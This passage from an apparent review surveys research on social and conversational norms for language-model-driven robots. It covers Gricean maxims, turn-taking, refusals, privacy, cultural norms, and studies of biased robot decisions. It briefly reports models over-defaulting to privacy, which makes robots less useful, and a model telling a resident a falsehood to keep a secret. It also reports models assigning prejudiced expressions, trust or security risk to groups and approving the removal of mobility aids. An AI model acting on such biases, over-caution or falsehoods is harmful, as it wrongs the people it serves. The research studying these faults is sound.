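- manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

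The robot's reply about the wine breaks the maxim of quantity. Listeners also rely on the maxims to work out what a speaker means but doesn't say. If someone answers "Is Anna home?" with "Her car is outside", the listener assumes the remark is relevant and concludes that Anna is probably home. In the same way, the guest will wonder why the robot mentioned the price, and may take it as a hint to drink water.

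Other norms govern when to speak. When people talk, the gap between one speaker and the next can be as short as 0.2 seconds, so a listener has to predict when a turn will end. Politeness norms protect what linguists call face. Positive face is a person's wish to be well thought of, and negative face is their wish to act freely. Refusing a request threatens both. Politeness also depends on the speaker's role. A robot that teaches a class can ask a student to let it finish, but a kitchen robot that said this to its owner might seem rude.

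### Writing Grice's maxims into a prompt

In *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) added the maxims to the prompt of a software agent run by GPT-4. The agent helps a person reach a gem in a grid of colored keys and locked doors. It uses the maxims mainly to check the person's instructions. An instruction that leaves out an essential detail breaks quantity, and one that mentions a key that isn't there breaks quality. "Can you dance?" breaks relation, and "unlock a red door" breaks manner if there are two identical red doors. Under a further norm, called inference, the agent fills in missing details itself, but for the other three problems it asks the person a question and offers options.

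The prompt instructs the agent to name the broken maxim and explain its reasoning before it replies. In one test, the person asked for "the red keys" on a grid with three red keys, where the gem was behind two red doors. The agent classified the request as incomplete, worked out that the person needed two keys, and fetched the nearest two. A version of the agent given the same background information but no norms fetched only one.

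| | Without norms | With norms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions | 74.7% | 95.3% |
| Correct options when asking a question | 90.7% | 97.7% |
| Relevance of replies | 76.4% | 96.4% |
| Clarity of replies | 80.9% | 96.8% |
| Average length of reply, in characters | 401 | 228 |

The agent with norms also classified 52 of the 55 instructions correctly. Its three errors were clear instructions that it took to be incomplete.

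These results are weak evidence about collaboration with people, because Saad and colleagues report no participants. The 55 instructions were written in advance, and the first author scored the replies. The agent with norms also had the extra step of diagnosing each instruction before answering, so a checklist not based on Grice might have helped as much.

The replies are probably shorter partly because of the format. In the published examples, the agent with norms puts its reasoning about the instruction under a separate heading, while the other agent includes this reasoning in its reply. Length matters more in speech than in text because a listener can't skim. The simulated household of Kim and colleagues uses a speaking rate of 0.4 seconds per word. At that rate, the average reply would take about 27 seconds without the norms and 15 seconds with them, which is still long for an answer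 to a request for a key.

### Pauses and interruptions

Many robots start to reply after a fixed period of silence. A short period makes the robot interrupt people who pause to think, while a long one delays every reply. Skantze and Irfan (2025), in *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction*, replaced this rule with two models trained on conversations between people. One uses the words so far to estimate whether the speaker has finished, so it gives a low probability after "I would like to order a". The other uses only sound, and predicts who will be speaking over the next 0.6 seconds and the 1.4 seconds after that.

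The sound model also helps when someone speaks while the robot is talking. If the model predicts that the person will speak both now and afterwards, the robot stops at the next word. If the person is only saying "yeah", the model typically predicts that they will speak now but that the robot will speak afterwards, so the robot continues. The system also starts preparing replies before the person has finished, and discards them if the person then says something different.

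In the trial, 39 adults used each system to discuss ethical dilemmas with a robot head for seven minutes. GPT-3.5 wrote the robot's replies. The participants then listened to the recordings and marked the places where the robot hadn't let them speak. The new system cut the median delay from 2.7 to 1.5 seconds and the share of the robot's turns that interrupted someone from 16.6% to 6.9%. Adjusting the silence period would normally improve one of these figures and worsen the other.

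The comparison was slightly biased toward the new system. The old one didn't let people interrupt and showed a red light when it wasn't listening, and participants might have counted having to stop talking for the light as an interruption. Still, 27 of the 39 participants preferred the new system, and nine preferred the old one. Some participants liked how the light paced the conversation. Participants didn't rate the old system as significantly slower to respond, perhaps because a pause seems natural before a difficult question.

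A delay of 1.5 seconds is still several times longer than the gaps between people. Faster language models and speech software would shorten it, but they wouldn't help a robot tell a pause from the end of a turn. Kim and colleagues' results don't show whether newer models do better on either problem, because their simulator passes speech to the model only after the speaker has finished, and stops its clock while the model generates an answer.

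In *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots*, Cao, Moon and colleagues (2025) studied what a robot should do when a person interrupts it. They first analyzed 246 interruptions in online videos of discussions, talk shows and press briefings. Speakers usually kept talking when someone agreed with them or supplied a word, but often gave way when someone disagreed or changed the subject. The researchers built a robot that follows similar rules. A small language model classifies each interruption, and the robot then keeps talking, answers a question before resuming, or stops. If someone tries to take over within five seconds of the robot starting to speak, it says something like "Let me finish my thought", summarizes what it had left to say and gives way.

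To provoke interruptions, the researchers had the robot talk for about a minute at a time, once about something unrelated to the task. It successfully handled 104 of 111 interruptions by 21 participants. The researchers estimate that a robot that always stopped would have handled 94, so most of the success didn't depend on working out why the person had interrupted. In 43 cases the robot stopped simply because it recognized its name or the word "stop". The classifier was right in 44 of the 55 cases that reached it. Participants who had more of their interruptions mishandled felt less included in the discussion, but this finding is tentative because there were only seven failures.

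Some participants didn't want the robot to finish what it was saying. One said they were using it as a tool, and that their speech should take precedence over the robot's. Others disliked interrupting it by saying "stop" or its name, because this would be rude to a person. Designers can't settle these differences by copying human conversation, because the participants disagreed about whether the robot was a partner in the conversation.

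### Refusing a request

A robot that refuses a request needs a reason as well as tact. In *GPT-4 as a Moral Reasoner for Robot Command Rejection*, Wen, Ferraro and Matuszek (2024) wrote eight scenes in which someone asks a robot to break a norm, for instance by giving a student an answer during an exam. GPT-4 ranked five possible replies: agreeing, refusing without a reason, and refusing with a reason based on the context, the robot's role, or both. It never ranked agreeing among its top three.

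The researchers then showed each of 100 people one of the scenes. Eighty-one thought the robot should refuse. When asked which reason mattered most, 64 chose a different reason from the one in GPT-4's top reply, but 80 of the 100 rated that reply appropriate or highly appropriate. So at least 44 people (64 + 80 − 100) approved of the reply even though they thought a different reason mattered most.

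Their approval seems to have depended on whether they agreed that the robot should refuse. Those who agreed rated the reply 4.21 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.37 for those who thought it should comply. Whether they agreed with GPT-4 about the reason made no clear difference. Each person rated only one reply, so a high rating shows only that they found it acceptable. Wen and colleagues also suggest that reading the robot's explanation may have persuaded some of them.

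GPT-4's reasons matched people's in 36 cases, when about 35 would have matched by chance, given how often people and GPT-4 chose each type of reason. People also disagreed with one another, so no model could have matched everyone. Overall, 44 thought role and context equally important, 33 chose context and 23 chose role.

A robot's reason for refusing a request matters because the robot may apply it again. In one scene, the robot has already given a patient, Tim, his medication when the pharmacist asks for help dispensing it. "The medication is already dispensed" is a good reason to refuse. "A good teammate will not help another teammate dispense medication" leads to the same refusal, but a robot that acted on it would also refuse to help with Tim's next dose. GPT-4 sensibly ranked this role-based reason last, although it ranked role-based reasons first in three other scenes.

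The experiment didn't test whether GPT-4 could refuse tactfully, because all four refusals on its list began with "No, I cannot do it". When participants wrote their own replies, some softened the refusal. For example, the robot could suggest waiting until its supervisor, Sean, was there when asked to give him extra work, or offer to help a student understand an exam question when asked for the answer. Such replies protect face, and a current model might well produce them if it could write its own.

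People can also approve of a machine's answers without wanting to rely on them. In another experiment, participants put moral questions to Delphi, a model trained to answer them, through either a humanlike robot or a web page. They rated both versions highly for moral competence and considered them trustworthy. But Delphi didn't justify its judgments, which counted against it, and participants were hesitant to rely on such systems in the future. In Wen and colleagues' study, by contrast, every reply that people rated included a relevant reason. People may accept a reason they wouldn't have chosen more readily than no reason.

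### Following the habits of a group

Some conversational norms hold only within one group. In an office where people answer yes-or-no questions with a single word, a newcomer who adds three sentences of explanation will seem odd. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tested whether language models pick up such habits from 38 invented group chats. In each chat, the other members follow an unstated norm two or three times, and the model then writes the next message as a member of the group. The norms include never apologizing for an obvious mistake and responding to bad news with practical questions instead of sympathy.

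The researchers kept only chats in which an ordinary reply was unlikely to follow the norm. To check this, they gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview the final message without the examples of the norm, and dropped the chat if the model's reply followed the norm anyway. The table shows the percentage of chats in which at least two of a model's three replies followed the norm.

| Model | No hint | Told that a local norm may exist |
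|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8 | 84.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4 | 81.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9 | 36.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Average | 33.2 | 46.1 |

Only hinting that models should consider the group's tone and habits left the average score at 32.2%. When the researchers instead told models to find similar earlier messages and imitate the responses, scores could approach 100%. The models could evidently copy the group's habits, but usually didn't treat them as something to follow. NormAct's planners had a similar problem with norms they already knew.

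One chat is worth 2.6 points, so small differences in the table mean little. The scores are probably also somewhat too low. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all the replies, and of the 100 that a person also checked, it counted 29 as following the norm while the person counted 38. The results don't mean that models break two thirds of all group norms, because the researchers selected chats in which default behavior tends to fail.

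A low score might not be a fault in a robot, because the model plays a human member of the group in these chats. Friends who greet each other's bad news with sarcasm may not want sarcasm from a robot that serves them drinks. Nobody asked group members what they would want from a machine, and the answer could differ between norms. For example, short answers seem safer for a robot to copy than a refusal to apologize.

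### Keeping a confidence

Following a group's example can also lead a robot to reveal private information. *Got a Secret?* (2026) describes software agents that became more likely to share sensitive facts after seeing other agents do so. A household robot could be influenced in the same way by a family that gossips. People talk in front of it, and one resident may later ask it about another.

Research on privacy in conversation often uses a theory called contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information is shared according to the norms of its context. For example, a nurse may learn a patient's diagnosis but may not tell a neighbor. *CONFIDANT* (2022) applied a similar idea to robots before the current large language models existed. Its controller extracted details about a conversation and generated rules for whether the robot could tell other users what it had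 heard.

*Benchmarking LLM Privacy Recognition for Social Robot Decision Making* (Sullivan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares how 450 people and ten language models answered questions about how a robot should behave in 50 household scenes. In one scene, the robot rolls into a bedroom with its camera on while a father is watching a film with his young daughter and singing along. Agreement between people and models was generally low, and the models tended to choose highly private options by default. Adding examples to the prompt brought their answers closer to people's preferences. Too much caution also makes a robot less useful, for example when it won't tell someone whether their roommate is home.

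In tests by Kim and colleagues, newer models were better at understanding hints than at judging what to share with whom. The best models from six developers passed about 88% of episodes in which a resident meant something they didn't say outright, such as saying "It's arctic here" to ask for heating. Judging what to share was among their three weakest skills, which had pass rates between 63% and 68%.

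In one episode, Margaret has told the robot in confidence that an old friend plans to stay. Her husband, Arthur, asks it to get the blue guest towel ready if a friend is coming and to put it away if not, so either action would reveal whether to expect a visitor. GPT-6 Astra left the towel where it was and told Arthur to check with Margaret. Gemma 4 31B said it didn't know of any planned visits, which broke the maxim of quality, and put the towel on a shelf.

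A smaller Gemma model wrote that it wasn't authorized to discuss Margaret's plans, but never used the command that makes the robot speak. The benchmark counted its reasoning as correct. Yet if the robot had said this aloud, Arthur might well have guessed the secret, because a cooperative speaker with nothing to hide would have said that nobody was coming. Telling him to ask Margaret could give the same hint, unless the robot always refers questions about someone's plans to that person, even when there is no secret.

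## Whose norms a model supplies

Some couples would find it rude of a robot to send Arthur to his wife for an answer, and others would expect it. Norms belong to communities, but a language model can supply one without indicating whose it is. This can go wrong in three ways:

- The norm holds elsewhere but not here. A robot serving dinner in Cairo sees that a guest has left some food and asks what was wrong with it, although in Egypt leaving a little is a polite way to show appreciation.
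- The community is divided. A restaurant robot clears the plates of diners who have finished while their friends are still eating. Some diners find this attentive and others find it rude.
- The norm is a prejudice. A hotel robot with instructions to look out for intruders asks only Black guests to show their room keys.

The host in Cairo can correct the robot. No rule will suit every diner in the restaurant, but the robot can ask at each table. At the hotel, asking the staff could make things worse, because they may share the prejudice and see it as ordinary caution.

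### Where the norms come from

Much of the research on norms for robots relies on people in the United States. The workers who wrote NormBank's entries were English speakers living there in 2022. Ziems and colleagues recruited them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and accepted only people with an approval rate of at least 98% on earlier tasks. When an entry names another country, it records what someone in the United States believes about that country. The researchers also asked the workers about their political leanings and moral outlook, and published the answers so that others can study how these views affect the norms.

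The studies of how well models agree with people have a similar bias. The 555 people whose average ratings GPT-4.5 predicted so well lived in the United States, as did the 50 who judged whether to remove the shoe or the spoon. The main exception is the study by Eriksson and colleagues, which used a survey of 90 societies and found that models underestimate how much everyday norms vary between societies and misrepresent some of the differences.

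Suppose people rate eating on a bus at +1 in one society and −1 in another, and a model estimates +0.2 and −0.2. The model gets the direction right, but a robot that relied on it would treat eating on a bus as borderline in both societies. Consulting a second model may not help much, since models share many of their errors.

Experience with real robots is also concentrated in a few places. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (2026) notes that most published reports of deployments come from Western and industrialized countries. Its authors all work in North America or Europe. They interviewed experts from Asia and Australia but had not yet consulted anyone with a perspective from the global south.

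### Naming the country, a value or the rule

How much does a model need to be told before it can judge behavior in another culture? Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2025), in *NORMAD*, took etiquette norms for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an educational resource that Australian organizations created to teach the Australian public about other cultures. GPT-4 turned the norms into 2,633 short situations that don't mention a country. In one, Sarah goes to a friend's home for dinner and starts eating with her left hand. The model has to classify her behavior as acceptable, unacceptable or neutral, with one of three kinds of help:

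- the country, such as India;
- the country and an abstract value, such as respect for traditional cleanliness and hygiene;
- the rule itself, which is to avoid eating with the left hand.

| Correct answers | Country | Country and value | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51% | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 63% | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 59% | 82% |
| Llama 2 70B | 31% | 47% | 71% |
| People | – | 92% | 96% |

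The value helped all four models, but the rule helped three of them much more. A model given the rule only has to compare two pieces of text, while a model given the country has to recall the right custom. The comparison with people is a little unfair because the people given a country and a value judged only their own country. They came from India, China and South Korea, and each group judged just 12 situations.

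The scores are also low partly because of the "neutral" answer. In one situation, Alex is eating at a friend's house and offers some food to another friend who turns up unexpectedly. The expected answer is "neutral" because the norm for this situation is about complimenting the food. But many people would reasonably call Alex's behavior acceptable. Even with the rule, the five best models answered only 42% of the neutral cases correctly.

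Violations matter most for a robot. The five best models recognized 43% of them when given only the country, such as India, 51% when given the value, and 85% when given the rule.

The better models had a wider gap in accuracy between regions. When given a country and a value, they did better on situations from English-speaking countries than on those from African and Islamic countries, while the weaker models did poorly everywhere. Gift-giving was the hardest topic, probably because its norms can specify the number and color of the gifts.

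All of these models are now old, and newer ones surely know more customs. But even a model with a perfect score on the test could be wrong about a particular region, social class or family, because the Cultural Atlas describes each country's dominant customs.

### Robots that treat groups differently

More knowledge of etiquette wouldn't correct the hotel robot. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B for this kind of fault. They wrote unfinished sentences from a robot's point of view. In one, the robot can stand close to a person, at a moderate distance or far away, and the sentence stops just before the distance it will keep from a German person. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to the three endings, then replaced "German" with more than seventy other descriptions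 covering gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age.

In other sentences, the robot chose a facial expression, decided how far to trust a coworker, guessed how dirty someone's office was, judged security risks or set priorities for a rescue. No physical robot took part, but some robots choose actions by comparing probabilities in this way.

Many of the results match familiar prejudices. Mistral's most probable expression on seeing a Muslim, Jewish, Christian or Iraqi person was disgust, and on seeing an Arab person it was fear. It gave a probability of at least 0.7 that Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people were a high security risk. GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind and paralyzed people. It also predicted a dirty office for a "Gypsy", a word many Romani people consider a slur, but not for a "Romani" person.

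In another set of tasks, the robot chose between two people. The table shows the average difference in probability, with the order of the two people reversed in half of the prompts. A positive number means the model favored the man or the nondisabled person.

| Task | GPT-3.5, man or woman | Mistral, man or woman | GPT-3.5, nondisabled or disabled | Mistral, nondisabled or disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
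| Ask to carry a heavy box | 0.32 | −0.14 | 0.98 | −0.33 |
| Ask to cook dinner | −0.11 | −0.12 | 0.67 | −0.35 |
| Ask to do the laundry | −0.42 | −0.13 | 0.66 | −0.25 |
| Ask to serve coffee | 0.14 | −0.07 | 0.27 | −0.48 |
| Ask to take notes | −0.14 | −0.05 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| Help with luggage in a hotel | −0.43 | −0.14 | −0.97 | −0.28 |

GPT-3.5's preferences mix courtesy with prejudice. Many people would want a robot to help a disabled guest with their luggage first. But GPT-3.5 also preferred a nondisabled cook almost regardless of the disability, although being deaf doesn't stop anyone from making dinner. (The paper's text says that GPT-3.5 preferred women for serving coffee, but its figures show a slight preference for men.)

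Mistral's choices are harder to interpret. On average, it preferred people of other ages, such as a child or an elderly person, to "an adult" for carrying the heavy box. That doesn't match any common norm or prejudice, so some of its answers may depend on quirks of wording. Azeem and colleagues used only one wording for each task, and with more than seventy descriptions, some would get extreme scores by chance. But chance wouldn't explain why the six descriptions with the most harmful results for Mistral were Black, Palestinian, Jewish, "Gypsy", Muslim and Iraqi.

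### What later models do

Nobody appears to have repeated these tests on newer models. When a journal published the research, King's College London issued a statement, *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), describing such robots as "currently unsafe" for general use and calling for independent safety certification. Certification may be sensible, but tests of GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B can't show how much today's models discriminate.

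The closest recent evidence comes from software that makes decisions about people. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) gave four later models profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients that were identical except for names suggesting different races and genders. Across 7,909 decisions, the only consistent differences were in hiring, and they were small, at 0.16 to 0.31 of the typical variation between repeated answers. In each of these cases, names suggesting white men received the lowest scores. Designers therefore can't assume that a newer model has only a weaker form of an older model's biases.

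Morla and colleagues also describe an error that can make a model seem biased when it isn't. Researchers sometimes compare the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. But this gap grows with the number of groups. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the expected gap is 1.13σ for two values and 2.53σ for six. Six groups that a model treats identically will therefore seem to differ, on average, about 2.25 times as much as two runs do.

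Hiring decisions may reveal little about how a robot would treat someone it meets in a corridor. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) is closer to robotics. It reports that a vision-language model showed bias when choosing a robot's route after receiving a person's age and ethnicity, and it proposes privacy as a remedy. Withholding such details would prevent some discrimination, but the hotel robot may need to know that a guest uses a wheelchair, and its camera will reveal much of the rest.

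### Telling the robot whose norms apply

The easiest way to correct a norm from the wrong place is to name the culture in the prompt, and it is safer to do this by naming the location than by naming a person's nationality. "This restaurant is in Cairo" gives the model information about the customs most guests will expect, without leading it to infer a particular guest's preferences from their appearance. A prompt that says "this person is German" is almost the same as the ones Azeem and colleagues used to find discrimination. One of their tasks was based on earlier research in which robots chose their distance from a person according to that person's assumed cultural preferences.

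Guesses based on nationality are often wrong. In *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, for example, Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) showed 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan a picture of a cleaning robot and asked whether they would accept such robots in their city. The average rating on a scale from 1 to 7 was 5.74 in Germany and 5.44 in Japan. Ratings varied so much within each country that, assuming they were normally distributed, a randomly chosen person in Germany would be more accepting than one in Japan only about 56% of the time.

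The reasons behind the ratings differed more between Germany and Japan than the ratings themselves. Japanese participants felt more physically threatened by the robot than German participants did (an average of 3.27 versus 2.52). In the researchers' statistical model, acceptance depended directly on usefulness and interest in Germany, and on trust and fear in Japan. A designer might therefore make the robot's movements more predictable in Japan. However, participants only saw a picture of the robot and read a description, so people who meet it in a station might react differently.

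*Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) cites a study in which people's own cultural values predicted their acceptance of robots better than nationality did. It also cites an experiment in the United States and China in which people differed over how much a robot should do on its own initiative. These findings are compatible because countries can differ on average even when most of the variation is between individuals.

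Local data can supply customs that a model lacks. *Don't Box Me In* (2026) describes several methods that train models on cultural material, including dialogues generated by other models, but criticizes these methods for typically treating culture as fixed. Generated dialogues may also repeat assumptions about a culture already present in models, so local people would still need to check the dialogues.

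A local survey is feasible for a limited set of behaviors. In the American survey, about fifty people rated each scenario. To reach similar precision for a hundred behaviors in a hotel or hospital, a designer would need 5,000 ratings, which a hundred people could provide by rating fifty behaviors each. The designer should keep the individual ratings as well as the averages to see where the community is divided.

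When people disagree, the robot can often ask. "May I take your plate?" works for both kinds of diner. Rao and colleagues argue that people should be able to specify their own norms or opt out of adaptation, partly because a system that imitates a group's manners can seem manipulative. In the personalized version of RobotEQ, models judged preferences better when they had a profile of the person. But personal answers can't settle a dispute about a shared space. If one flatmate wants the robot to vacuum at night and another wants silence, the robot needs a rule that both accept, rather than just following whoever answered first.

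### Learning a group's norms by taking part

A robot could also learn norms as a newcomer does, by joining in and noticing how people react. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) tested this with six small language models. Each tried to achieve a goal in a short conversation with a larger model playing a character from China, France, Japan, New Zealand or Saudi Arabia. The character was supposed to agree only if the small model followed a local norm, and was not supposed to explain the norm.

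The larger model also scored each conversation from −1 for a violation to 1 for following the norm. In the most successful method, the learner then wrote down the norms it had inferred and received these notes in later conversations. The table shows the average scores of the best learner, Gemma 4 E4B.

| | China | France | Japan | New Zealand | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without notes | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
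| With notes | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.35 |

The notes helped in all five cultures but didn't close the gap between the cultures. All six models scored highest for New Zealand and lowest for China and Japan, which resembles the regional gap that Rao and colleagues found in older models. Yet most learners' notes were closer to the real norms for China than for New Zealand, according to an automatic measure of similarity. The learners evidently had more trouble acting on Chinese norms than inferring them.

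Some of the improvement came from repeating the same scenarios. The notes raised Gemma's average by 0.21 in repeated scenarios and by 0.12 in new ones. The learners also received a score after every conversation, which a robot wouldn't get from its hosts.

The grid world NormGym tests the same ability with 50 invented norms that no model could have learned in training. Li and colleagues gave each of seven language models 200 steps to learn a norm as a newcomer to a community of six to ten agents. The norms concern where agents may go, how or when they may act, how they line up, and who may use a door or seat.

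The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded 55.3% of the time in a familiar layout and 51.3% in a new one, so what it learned mostly carried over. It did worst at sharing doors and seats, at 30.3%. People reached 88%, but this figure overstates how well a typical person would do, because about four people tried each norm and Li and colleagues counted only the best performance.

Unlike the models, most human participants reported learning at least as much from watching others as from their own violations. The stronger models' understanding improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then largely leveled off, although they kept receiving penalties. Training a small model to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions raised its success on new norms from 0% to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from observing others.

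Norms would be harder to learn in a real household than in NormGym, where everyone is subject to one unchanging norm and every violation gets an immediate, visible penalty. A flatmate who sighs might be reacting to the robot or to a text message. If one diner thanks the robot for clearing the plates and another frowns, the robot may need to learn that there is no shared norm, which NormGym doesn't test.

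### When a group's norms are unjust

A robot that learns norms from a group can also learn the group's prejudices. In some of NormGym's norms, an agent's shirt color indicates its social group, which determines the door or seat it may use. The benchmark defines a norm by what the community punishes, so a successful newcomer learns to respect a segregated door in the same way as a line that bends to the left. This definition suits a test of learning, but a robot with no other standard would help enforce segregation in a real building.

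A learner can also infer a prejudice that nobody holds. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrongly inferred that agents had to stay away from members of other groups. The survey of landlords and unmarried couples suggests that a robot could make the same kind of mistake if it asked people about others' views.

Liu and colleagues' scenarios show how stereotypes can enter the material a model learns from. The researchers asked people from each culture to check 100 scenarios, and 10% failed the check for stereotypes, mostly because of how they portrayed Japanese women's roles. If such a scenario presents serving tea as a woman's role, a model gets a higher score for learning that expectation.

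A robot's compliance can also strengthen a norm. According to Bicchieri, people follow social norms partly because they expect others to. If a household robot sends cleaners to the back door every day, residents and visitors have more reason to think the rule is normal, even if most of them privately dislike it.

However, a robot that doesn't adapt still follows some norms, probably the ones most common in its training text, and the host in Cairo has good reason to object to them. The objection to adapting therefore applies more strongly to unlimited adaptation than to adaptation in general. Designers could let the robot learn how people greet, eat and line up, but forbid it to learn rules that discriminate against people because of characteristics such as race or religion. They shouldn't count on the model to refuse such rules by itself, because in the safety tests that King's College London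 describes, models overwhelmingly approved a command to take away someone's wheelchair, crutch or cane.

About 24% of NormBank's norms involve characteristics such as age, gender, religion or country. Many norms like these are harmless or kind, such as offering an elderly person a seat, so banning every norm that mentions a group would go too far. A better test is whether the people a norm disadvantages would accept it. Ziems and colleagues similarly propose giving the people a norm affects control over auditing it. This only works if those people can speak freely. A cleaner may not object in front of her employer to a rule that cleaners use the back door, so the designer would have to ask cleaners separately, before the robot learns the rule from the family.

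## Objections from the designers of explicit norm systems

Suppose the cleaners object, and the family agrees to drop the back-door rule. In an explicit norm system, someone can delete one entry. If the robot took the rule from a language model, which has no such entry, the designer has to find a prompt or further training that changes the robot's behavior, and then check that nothing else has changed.

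Designers of explicit norm systems object to language models as a source of norms because of problems like this. Some of their objections also apply to explicit systems.

### Norms that people can inspect and revise

The back-door case illustrates an argument that follows from the program of Malle and Scheutz, who put the norm system before every other part of moral competence:

1. People who live or work with a robot must be able to inspect its norms, rank them by force and revise them.
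2. A language model's weights, the adjustable values that determine its output, contain no separate norms that anyone can inspect, rank or revise.
3. So a robot whose norms exist only in such weights isn't competent with norms.

Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, add that inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers people's goals by watching them, can't tell duties from habits. This objection is weaker against language models, because text also contains words such as "must", "rude" and "optional".

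Defenders of language models, such as the philosopher Seth Lazar in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, reply that capable AI agents will face too many kinds of situation for a list of rules to cover. Any list will be incomplete and ambiguous, so something has to interpret it.

A robot's behavior can also be hard to revise when its norms are written down. AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes "normative restraining bolts", which train a software agent by penalizing it for violating explicit norms. This method can handle exceptions, as well as duties that arise only after a violation, such as apologizing. But developers have to tune the penalties by trial and error, which is hardest when norms conflict, and they have to retrain the agent whenever a norm changes. If they deleted a rule that sends cleaners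 to the back door, a robot built this way would keep following it until it was retrained. A newer version, which treats each norm as a separate objective, aims to fix these problems.

Other critics worry that someone could rewrite a robot's explicit norms for harmful purposes. Arnold and Scheutz answer that a robot without norms is just as vulnerable to error, deception and malice. An intruder who can edit a norm list could probably edit a model's prompt too.

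The claim about weights still holds in practice. *Reporting Guidelines for Large Language Models in Human–Robot Interaction* (Matuszek, Williams and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges some progress in understanding what such models have learned, but still describes them as largely opaque. However, a model can follow norms that are kept outside it. When Kim and colleagues reversed a family's written rules, models that had followed the original rules almost always followed the reversed ones. The objection therefore succeeds against a robot whose norms are only in a model's weights, but not against one that uses a model to apply a written list.

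### Norms too obvious to write down

Abrams and colleagues suspect that the text used to train language models leaves out the norms a household robot needs. People seldom write down everyday physical norms, because everybody already follows them. Abrams and colleagues therefore say that these norms "may be difficult to learn" from text, which is easier to defend than the claim that text can't teach them at all.

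A norm can shape a text that never states it. For example, a character in a novel may apologize for picking up someone else's glass. Lazar thinks models acquire some deep moral understanding just by learning to predict text.

Abrams and colleagues built SNIC to investigate this, but its scores don't settle the question, since a model can have learned a norm and still fail to apply it. In NormAct, Gemini usually followed an unstated norm once someone had described the relevant facts of the scene, so it must already have learned most of those norms. There is better evidence for the weaker objection that text gives a distorted picture of some norms. All four models in the American survey rated mumbling at the movies too harshly, perhaps because people who write about mumbling are usually complaining about it.

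Hand-built systems have the same problem. A designer filling in a norm table will probably forget some obvious norms, as people did when Malle and colleagues asked them to list norms.

Researchers could test the objection with a model whose training text is public. They would count how often the text states each of several hundred norms, then check whether the model does worse on the rarely stated ones. If it did as well on these as on the frequently stated ones, the objection would fail.

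### Certifying an inconsistent model

A hospital will want evidence that a robot behaves properly before letting it onto a ward. This leads to another argument:

1. To certify a robot, testers must be able to infer from the scenes they tried how it will behave in similar ones.
2. Language models sometimes give different answers to nearly identical scenes.
3. So testers can't certify a robot that relies on one.

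Abrams and colleagues report such inconsistencies in SNIC. In *Scarecrows in Oz*, Williams, Matuszek and colleagues (2023) add that one model can produce very different results from run to run, and that performance can change between versions for no visible reason. They emphasize the lack of guarantees but ask for clear reporting rather than a ban.

There is good evidence that models are inconsistent. UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, describes a paper in *Nature* by the philosopher Joshua May, researchers at Google DeepMind and others. The paper discusses models that gave opposite answers to identical questions depending only on whether the prompt asked for a brief open answer or offered multiple choices.

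Lazar describes a more systematic test, for which he and two colleagues wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, making the outcome steadily better or worse. For example, a robot might break one plate in the first version, two in the second, and so on up to seven. The model repeatedly chooses between each version and some other outcome, such as the robot waking a guest. The more plates the robot breaks, the less often the model should choose that option. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a model trained only to predict text. Lazar warns that these forced choices aren't meant to predict what a model would do in real situations.

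Inconsistency doesn't rule out certification, however, because testers can still measure how often the system fails. Suppose they draw n scenes at random from those the robot will meet, and the robot breaks no norm in any of them. If it breaks a norm in a share p of all such scenes, the probability of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n. After 300 clean scenes, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the robot breaks a norm in no more than about 1% of scenes, even if the model treats similar scenes differently.

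Testing for norm violations works only if the scenes are typical and the model stays the same. If the developer updates the model, the testers have to start again. A limit of 1% may also be too high, since a robot that makes a thousand decisions a day could still break norms ten times a day. To show that the robot breaks a norm in no more than one scene in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 scenes without a violation.

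An explicit system can offer a stronger guarantee, because a program can check that no plan includes vacuuming while the robot's records say that someone is asleep. The guarantee doesn't cover a sleeper the camera missed, and not all explicit methods provide one. For example, AIhub notes that the original restraining bolts couldn't guarantee that an agent trained as well as possible would minimize violations.

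### Giving the real reason

People use the reasons a robot gives to correct it. If the robot says it didn't vacuum because Anna was asleep, she can explain that she was only resting her eyes and doesn't mind the noise. But if the robot actually stayed away because of the hour, her explanation won't change what it does tomorrow.

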